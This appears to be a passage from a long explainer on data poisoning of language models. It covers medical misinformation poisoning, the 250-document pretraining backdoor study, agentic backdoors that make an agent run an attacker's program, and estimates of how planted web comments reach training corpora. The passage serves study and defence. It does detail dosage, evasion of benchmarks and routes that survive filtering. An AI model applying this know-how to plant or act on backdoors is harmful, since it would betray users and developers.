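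The amount of poison is close to what Zhang and colleagues apparently used for each planted belief, about 1 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. The effects in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences and the other looked for harm in what the model wrote. But both suggest that poisoning 0.001% of tokens can shift what a model tends to claim about a subject.

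An unpoisoned model also makes medical errors, and the 4.8% is in addition to those. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examines how unsupported medical claims in open training corpora affect models trained on them. False claims of this sort get into a corpus without any attacker, because people publish them believing they are true.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the poison

The poisoned models scored as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Artsi and colleagues conclude that conventional tests can miss this kind of corruption.

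Consider a hypothetical medical exam with 1,000 questions, of which 10 concern vaccines. An unpoisoned model gets half of the questions right. Poisoning makes the model miss three more vaccine questions, which is a serious change on that subject, but its total score falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary with a different random choice of questions, is

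√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The poison's effect is about a fifth of the standard error, so a developer comparing two total scores would reasonably treat the difference as noise.

A separate score for each medical subject would help, but the developer would need enough questions on every subject an attacker might choose. Having medical experts screen all the training data instead would be impractical and far too expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems.

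### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a link marked "treats" from a drug to a disease. Their software flags an answer if its medical relationships don't agree with those in the graph. It doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, and it runs on consumer hardware in close to real time, according to NYU Langone.

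In a simulation with poisoned models, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This percentage is its recall. Its precision is the percentage of flagged passages that really were harmful. The researchers combined the two in an F1 score of 85.7%, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, but that doesn't fit the other two numbers. Solving the formula for precision gives

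0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 80.3%,

so the 81.3% is probably a misprint. Either way, about one flag in five was a false alarm.

False alarms would make up a far larger share of flags in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If half of the passages in the simulation were harmful, the screen would catch 919 of every 1,000 harmful passages and flag about 225 of every 1,000 harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 chatbot answers were harmful, the screen would catch 92 of them and flag about 2,230 harmless answers, so only about one flag in 25 would be correct. The even split is only illustrative, but precision inevitably drops as harmful answers become rarer.

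A hospital might accept that if the software only sends flagged answers to a clinician for a second look. The software would be much less useful if it blocked every answer it flagged. Babatunde Carew, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, asks for research that compares tools for catching harmful answers.

Any such screen also depends on the graph, which may lack new or rarely studied facts and which someone has to correct when medical knowledge changes. *Diagnosing our datasets* recommends knowledge-graph checks as one of several safeguards for health information. These checks work only in subjects that have a reliable graph, and they leave the poisoned text in the corpus, where the next model will learn from it.

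### The experiments can't separate share from count

Zhang and colleagues always used a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so each time they cut the poisoned share to a tenth, they also cut the number of poisoned tokens to a tenth. Their results fit equally well with the claim that denial of service needs about 0.001% of tokens and the claim that it needs about 1 million tokens in a corpus of any size. Both groups describe their results as percentages, which could lead readers to assume the first claim.

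At a poisoned share of 0.01%, 10 million poisoned tokens worked about equally well in models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Within that range, a larger model didn't need noticeably more poison if the corpus stayed the same. The experiment didn't test what happens when developers train larger models on more text, as they usually do.

The medical result has the same limit. It comes from a single test with 1 million poisoned tokens in 100 billion, so it can't show whether the share or the count of poisoned tokens produced the 4.8% increase. Comparing it with the denial-of-service result doesn't help, because both experiments used the same number of poisoned tokens and the same corpus size.

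The two interpretations give very different predictions for larger corpora. In this table, each poisoned document has 500 tokens, like the vaccine articles, and the largest corpus is the Olmo 3 mix.

| Tokens in the corpus | Documents needed if share matters (0.001%) | Documents needed if count matters (1 million tokens) | Share of tokens if count matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.001% |
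| 1 trillion | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5.93 trillion | about 119,000 | 2,000 | about 0.00002% |

The middle row describes an experiment that would show whether the share or the count of poisoned tokens matters. In a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, 1 million poisoned tokens are only 0.0001%, the share at which Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect. The attack should fail if the share matters, but work as well as it did in the smaller corpus if the count matters. Souly and colleagues later ran this kind of experiment on smaller corpora, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean text.

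The answer matters even more for attacks that poison 0.1% of tokens, because that share of the Olmo 3 mix is 5.9 billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Dolma 1.6.

The answer might also differ between backdoors and beliefs. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that rarely occurs elsewhere, so the model sees little or no clean text that would train it to respond differently. But a false claim about vaccines competes with all the other text about vaccines in the corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 10 million tokens of accurate text about vaccines, and an attacker adds 1 million tokens of false text. The poison is 0.001% of the corpus but about 9% of the text on vaccines. If the corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of subjects, the same amount of poison falls to about 1% of the text on vaccines.

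A fixed number of poisoned documents could therefore be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on a corpus of any size, but too few to change what the model says about a widely discussed subject. An obscure product or a rare disease would be easier to target, because there is less accurate text to outweigh the false claims.

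## Backdoors from 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published an experiment that could separate the effect of the share of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. It was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was the largest study of data poisoning to that date, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. In models of every size they tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

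### Seventy-two models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and twice their optimal amounts, which made eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They ran each of these 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training.

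They planted the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had tested, because its effect can be measured during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured that early, because before safety training a model tends to continue a harmful text whether or not the trigger is present.

At intervals during training, the researchers took 300 passages of ordinary text that the model hadn't trained on. They had the model continue each passage twice, once with the trigger added at the end and once without it, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations:

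rise = perplexity with the trigger − perplexity without the trigger.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because a rise that large visibly degraded the text. Anthropic's charts show that the two largest models stayed below about 30 without the trigger. For a model at 30, a rise of 50 would be like going from 30 to 80 equally likely options at each token. Measuring the rise also keeps a model that always writes badly from counting as backdoored.

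### A larger share failed where a smaller one worked

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's charts, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker who places 250 of them contributes

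250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 250 poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion for the smallest model. If the attack on the larger model had needed the same share of poisoned data as the attack on the smallest, it would have required about 5,400 documents.

The table gives the share of tokens for all eight combinations, assuming the same average length in the runs with 100 documents.

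| Model | Tokens in the corpus | 100 documents (all failed) | 250 documents (all worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
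| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the poisoned share of the corpus doesn't determine whether the attack works, because they all use the same model. The attack failed at 0.0028% of a small corpus but worked at 0.0018% of a corpus four times as large, which contained more poisoned documents. The contrast is greater across models, where the share that failed in the top row is about 17 times the share that worked in the bottom one.

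These results also fit those of Zhang and colleagues, whose minimum for the same backdoor was between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. In the newer experiment, 168,000 poisoned tokens were too few and 420,000 were enough.

The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, but the timing of the effect helps to narrow the range. Perplexity stayed flat for much of training and then climbed steeply. In the three larger models the climb began after roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents, judging by Anthropic's charts, and in the smallest after about 190. A run with only 100 documents would have ended before the climb or just as it was starting. The smallest model needed the most poisoned documents, so the number was only approximately constant across model sizes.

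### Why extra clean text made so little difference

One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that model size matters too. Larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn a pattern from fewer examples. Extra clean text might weaken a backdoor slightly while a larger model learns it slightly faster, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

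The runs on half and double the usual data help separate the effect of dilution from that of sample efficiency, because they changed the size of the corpus but not the model. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution had little effect over this fourfold range, and sample efficiency had little to offset. Over the full range from 12 to 260 billion tokens, the model and the corpus grew together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

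Other studies offer some evidence that larger models need less poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains instead of changing the whole model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in a model with 7 billion. However, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on the gibberish backdoor when every model trained on the same corpus.

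If an attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, larger models would be easier targets, even if they learned no more from each example than smaller ones do. Their developers collect text from more pages, which gives an attacker more places to plant those documents.

### A language switch, and how the poison was spread

A model that produces gibberish has broken down, so the team also tested the English-to-German backdoor, which changes what the model does but leaves it working. To avoid the cost of full training runs, they used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published copies saved at many points in its training. The researchers could load the copy from halfway through, add poisoned text and continue the original training procedure.

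This let them control exactly when poisoned samples appeared in training. A model trains on one batch of text samples at a time, and its parameters are updated once per batch. Each update is called a gradient step. Pythia's full training took 143,000 steps, with batches of 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens each. In a poisoned batch, 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples were poisoned, and the researchers inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

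The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. In one comparison, the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates.

When each batch contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. Each batch produces one update, averaged over its samples. 100 poisoned samples in a single batch therefore change the parameters once, in much the same direction, while the same samples spread over 100 batches contribute to 100 updates, each starting from where the previous one left the model.

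The hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers used batches made up entirely of poison, and the backdoor worked after about four batches, which is only four gradient steps but 4,096 poisoned samples. The number of steps and the number of samples seem to matter together, but the researchers leave the question open.

In the same test, the amount of earlier clean training hardly mattered. The team started from copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and used the same learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) for all three. Each copy learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches.

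Poisoned documents scattered across the web are unlikely to share a training batch often enough to matter. If the 13-billion-parameter model had used batches as large as Pythia's, its corpus would have filled about 124,000 of them, and almost all of the 250 poisoned documents would have landed in different batches. Even a corpus of 12 billion tokens would fill about 5,700 batches, and on average only about five pairs of poisoned documents would share one.

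The German backdoor was also hard to notice. Without the trigger, the poisoned models kept writing in English. Right after poisoning, text resembling the trigger sometimes made them switch to German, but this became rare with further training on clean data. On eight standard tests, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of an unpoisoned one.

### Decay under clean training

When the researchers stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. Every version started with a success rate near 100%, but the speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

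In a separate run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 10 clean steps to 100 lowers it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A developer who tries to remove a backdoor this way gets most of the benefit early, and each further drop takes longer.

These tests cover only a small part of a real training run. Pythia's 1,700 steps are about 1.2% of its full schedule. A single burst of poison near the beginning of pretraining would be followed by far more clean text than in these tests. Poisoned pages scattered at random avoid this long clean stretch, because the model keeps training on new ones until the end.

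### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so it is easier to vary the amount of clean data by a large factor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Each result was the median of five runs.

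They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. Fifty poisoned samples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

The researchers also searched for a formula that fits these results. For GPT-3.5 and the German backdoor, with β poisoned samples in a dataset of n, they obtained

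success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

With no poison the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for β shows how many extra poisoned samples it takes to keep the same success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000:

extra samples = ln(ln 50,000 ÷ ln 500) ÷ ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5.

Five more poisoned samples would make up for a hundredfold increase in data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one describes the range they tested but is a poor basis for predicting what happens in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

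The count also depends on how the developer trains the model. Reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples GPT-3.5 needed from about 20 to 90. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. A number such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular behaviour and training procedure, and a corpus with fewer poisoned documents isn't necessarily safe.

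### Harder behaviours

Teaching a model to produce gibberish or German is simple, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The fine-tuning experiments partly answer this, because complying with a harmful request requires a coherent reply, and the number of poisoned samples still mattered more than their share of the data.

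Later fine-tuning studies found the same pattern, although the counts differ. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a harder target, a backdoor that makes an agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs) call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in the smallest dataset, where 750 examples were 49% of the total. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

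The *SilentCall* results suggest that a more complex behaviour can require considerably more poisoned examples, without the poisoned share of the data becoming decisive. They are weaker evidence on dilution than those of Souly and colleagues, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, the models behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. With less clean data, their behaviour revealed the backdoor even without the trigger.

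All of these experiments planted backdoors, so they don't show whether a fixed number of documents is also enough for belief manipulation, where a planted claim has to compete with accurate text on the same subject. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently repeated the 72 pretraining runs. The follow-up studies use fine-tuning, which costs far less and involves much smaller datasets.

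### Larger models and longer training

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and leading developers train much larger ones. The attack showed no sign of weakening over a twentyfold increase in model size, and larger models' better sample efficiency would help the attacker. But applying the result to larger models is an extrapolation, and Anthropic says nobody yet knows how far the trend continues.

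The experiment falls further short of Olmo 3 in the amount of training text than in the number of parameters. The Olmo 3 mix is about 23 times as large as the largest corpus in the experiment, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.000007% of it. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40. Given their half and double runs, it is reasonable to expect dilution to stay weak somewhat beyond that range, but an effect too small to see over a factor of four could matter over a factor of a hundred.

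The *Gaperon* backdoors show that a backdoor can form even in a model trained on trillions of tokens. Finding the minimum number of poisoned documents needed at that scale would be expensive, because it would require several training runs of that length with different amounts of poison.

### Survival through post-training

The 72 models were only pretrained. People normally use models that have also been post-trained, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

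They ran a small simulation with the German backdoor, training the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which the user asks in German and the assistant answers in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. The backdoor persisted slightly more in two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5, but 100 such examples still brought its success rate below 30%.

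This simulation favours the defender because it trains the model against the behaviour the attacker planted. A real developer would have no particular reason to train a model not to switch unexpectedly into German. But safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it may remove a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that their gibberish backdoor survived post-training but their jailbreak backdoor did not.

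In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues) reported a more realistic test of whether poisoned pretraining text could plant a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Carlini and Rando worked on both this paper and the 2025 experiment, so this isn't a fully independent check.

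The team trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Post-training used only clean data. The team first trained the models on about 144,000 example answers, half of them about command-line work, and then on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for safety. Finally, the team trained them on 200 command-line tasks, using software to check whether each solution worked.

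Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other is ordinary text that would come up in a chosen target's work, so the attacker has nothing more to do after the poisoning. The researchers tested each trained agent on about 1,000 prompts for each kind of trigger, running every prompt 32 times. The table shows results for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison, averaged over three training runs.

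| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger: single attempt | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about half the time. Hu and colleagues justify counting any success because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That measure is fair for an attacker who wants to reach many users, but the single-attempt rate better reflects the danger to one person giving one instruction.

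The two measures together also show that the rare trigger works on only some prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, the percentage with at least one success would be

1 − 0.982^32 ≈ 44%.

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, and most never set off the backdoor at all.

Post-training made this backdoor work more often instead of removing it. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts averaged 30% after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent. It rose to 92% after training on example answers, and the next two stages of post-training barely changed it. This safety training did not target the planted command.

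Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and agents trained on clean text never did. The two groups' average scores on general benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point.

The attack grew stronger with model size even though all three sizes trained on the same corpus, which supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same poison. But three training runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger ended with rates from 24% to 84%. The other way of writing the poison had little effect after post-training, reaching at most 3.2% over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues tested only fixed commands, and their models were small compared with those behind commercial agents. They added the poison to text that had already been filtered for quality.

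### Far more than 250 documents for an agent

In this corpus, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. In five runs with 250 documents, at all three model sizes, nothing remained of the backdoor after post-training.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because the attack had to teach a harder behaviour that would last through full post-training. The documents were also much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. A closer match to the earlier poison is 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens. In one run of the largest model with 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and on about 0.07% of single attempts. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the effect is probably real but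 very weak. Three runs of smaller models with 2,500 documents gave rates of 0.1% or zero.

It remains unclear whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rates over 32 attempts were 0.6% for a corpus of 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for 40 billion and 0.8% for 100 billion. The model's size changed with the corpus, and each figure comes from a single run. Given how much repeated runs varied in the main experiment, the differences could easily be chance.

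The 250 documents are therefore best understood as the number needed for a simple backdoor before post-training. A backdoor that controls an agent seems to need many more. A determined attacker could use a language model to produce as much text as the strong results at 0.1% required, but getting half a million documents into a corpus would be a separate difficulty.

### What a fixed count asks of a filter

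If a constant number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor, a filter should be judged by the number of poisoned documents it lets through, however small their share of the corpus. For the gibberish backdoor, 100 poisoned documents were harmless in every run. To get down to 100, a filter would have to remove 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker places 250, 96% if the attacker places 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker places 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything, and they recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run.

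Anthropic is more optimistic about defense because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then examine both the corpus and the finished model. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed.

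## Comments on ordinary web pages: how much planted text reaches the corpus

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents straight into the training data. An outsider would have to post them on other people's websites, and they would reach the training data only if a crawler collected them and a developer's filters kept them. In a July 2026 paper, Graf and colleagues tried to estimate how often this would work for text that strangers can add to ordinary web pages, mainly through comment sections. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that the text gets through each stage between the page and the finished corpus, then multiplies those chances.

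### From comment box to corpus

For a page picked at random from a crawl, the estimate is

inclusion probability = chance that the page has comments × chance that text extraction keeps them × chance that the page passes the filters.

Each chance applies only to pages that got through the stage before, so multiplying them gives the chance of getting through all three.

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Text extraction, the step that turns a page's code into plain text, kept the comments on 71.9% of those. For the last factor they used Dolma 3, the pipeline that produced the Olmo 3 corpus. The share of pages that got through its fixed rules, deduplication and quality selection was

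28.8% × 40.4% × 47.1% ≈ 5.5%.

The product is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Pages remaining from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comments | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| Page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 134 |

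At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

The attack would take less work than the figure of 190,000 pages suggests, because that figure counts random pages from the crawl, and about 184,000 of them would have no comments. An attacker could see which pages have a comment section and would skip the rest. On pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take roughly 6,300 comments.

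But a comment is usually much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. At 100 tokens each, 250 comments contain only 25,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in that experiment. To match that total, an attacker would need 4,200 comments in the corpus, and would have to post more than 100,000 to get that many included. Souly and colleagues didn't test poison in such small pieces, so it is unclear whether the number needed in the corpus is closer to 250 or 4,200.

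Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the planted claims in the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but the survival rate did not increase significantly. This makes sense if the filters judge whole pages, because a comment is a small part of most pages and has little effect on the page's score.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

An attacker could also put text on someone else's page through advertising, because ad networks fill the space automatically and the site's owner doesn't approve each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements.

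Common Crawl misses most advertisements because it saves the code that a site's server sends but doesn't run the scripts in it. A typical advertisement appears only when a script runs in the reader's browser and requests it from the ad network. In the crawled copies, 92.9% of the ad slots were empty placeholders, 6.9% were signals the team couldn't classify, and 0.15% were image banners with no text to extract.

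Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the team visited 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of them displayed the ad in a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% of the slots had text in the page itself. Two thirds of that text was Google's own list of suggested topics and the rest was stray program code, so none of it came from an advertiser.

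Ad networks use these frames to keep advertisements from interfering with the page, and the frames also happen to protect training data. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a site's own staff put into the page. The site's owner chooses these, which makes it hard to place many at once.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this step. They took pages that had passed every quality filter and added the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

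| Poison | Documents tested | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Obeying a harmful request after a trigger | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, harmful answer 70.0% |
| Claim that one product beats another | 300 | 65.3% |

A rewriter fixes whatever looks like a mistake, including strings of random characters and odd triggers. An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents before rewriting for 250 to remain afterward. About two thirds of the slanted claims remained, because a fluent claim that one car maker is better than another contains nothing to fix.

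Rewriting therefore defends well against crude backdoors but poorly against belief manipulation. Graf and colleagues chose belief manipulation for their training experiments because it had the best chance of surviving. Rewriting also protects only the text that a developer rewrites. Ettinger and colleagues describe the web text in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix as natural data, sampled from crawled pages.

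### Can a stranger really post there?

The first factor, 3.4%, comes from searching the stored code of pages for comments. That code may contain a comment form even though the site's server rejects automated posts, sends new comments to a moderator or deletes most of them as spam. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may be too high for this reason. An archive also contains only comments that moderators hadn't removed before the crawler visited. Comments removed earlier left no trace, so we can't tell from the archive how many attempts failed.

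In a separate count, the team found 372,883 pages with comment systems in 100 archive files from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. Only 84,429 of them (23%) had a form that appeared to accept comments without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages where visitors must register, it overstates what an anonymous poster could reach. If only 23% of that 3.4% were open to anonymous comments, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

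The team posted test comments only on its own copies of a WordPress site, with the default settings, because posting on a live website could have harmed the site or its users. The comments appeared in the scraped pages and in the extracted text. This confirms that the software treats a planted comment like any other, but the test doesn't show whether the comment would survive on a live site, where a moderator could remove it or visitors could report it as spam.

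WordPress, a program for running blogs and other websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comment systems and accounted for about 79% of the open forms. A stricter default setting in WordPress could shrink the first factor considerably. Developers could also reduce the second factor by stripping comments during extraction, but they would lose a lot of genuine discussion. Graf and colleagues suggest both measures, along with comparing snapshots of the same page to find newly added text.

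### One pipeline out of many

The 5.5% comes from a single pipeline, and other pipelines keep very different shares of the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained the poisoned models, reconstructed three widely used public pipelines for turning Common Crawl into training text. They ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through each reconstruction. FineWeb kept 8.7% of the pages, C4 kept 15.3% and DCLM kept 0.2%.

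The next table replaces the 5.5% with those rates. Its figures depend on the assumptions that each pipeline's extraction software keeps comments as often as the software Graf and colleagues used, and that pages with comments pass the filters as often as other pages.

| Pipeline | Pages that pass | Resulting inclusion probability | Random pages needed for 250 inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 5.5% | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
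| FineWeb | 8.7% | 0.21% | about 120,000 |
| C4 | 15.3% | 0.37% | about 67,000 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 0.005% | about 5 million |

The DCLM figure is imprecise, because 0.2% of 1,904 pages is about four pages. Even so, the strictest and most lenient pipelines differ by a factor of more than 70. Both assumptions could also be wrong. The three pipelines extract text differently. C4's method takes the text of the whole page, while FineWeb's is designed to pick out the main content and may leave out more of the comments. The figure for a company that keeps its filters secret could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

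Pages with comments were also kept at a higher rate in Dolma 3 than pages in general. About one in 18 passed, whereas Ettinger and colleagues used about one in 80 of the documents they started with. Deduplication across many snapshots may explain part of the gap.

When Ettinger and colleagues find several near-copies of a page, they keep only the one with the latest crawl date. A forum thread that crawlers saved twenty times may lose nineteen copies, but the remaining copy has the most recent comments. An estimate that treats every discarded copy as a failure would therefore be too low for a comment that stays on the page for months.

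HalfLife also assumes that filters remove poisoned text about as often as clean text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found good support for this when they compared poisoned documents from three published attacks (on a film-review classifier, a code-writing model and a chat assistant) with their clean originals. Across all their filters and pipelines, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version survived more often.

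### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% estimate for comments with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the pool for Olmo 3. Their estimate is about twice Wikipedia's share, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any filtering, whereas the 0.067% is 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents that remained after filtering and deduplication, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

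The difference is much larger when counted in documents. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, and 0.13% of those is about 330 million, roughly fifty times the number of Wikipedia documents in the pool.

That is the number of surviving pages on which a comment could have been planted. To poison them all, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments, which in this collection means 3.4% of 252.6 billion crawled copies, or about 8.6 billion. Many of the copies show the same page at different dates, but posting on every page would still be impractical. The 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for Wikipedia has the same weakness. Neither paper measures how many comments or edits an attacker could make before being blocked, which a useful comparison would need.

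### Training models on planted comments

To test whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing planted comments. The comments favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens.

The scores come from the name-swap comparison, in which a model with no preference would get 50%. The unpoisoned models scored between 52% and 55% before post-training. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to those scores, averaged over the three pairs. The "after" columns show results after supervised fine-tuning.

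| Parameters | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
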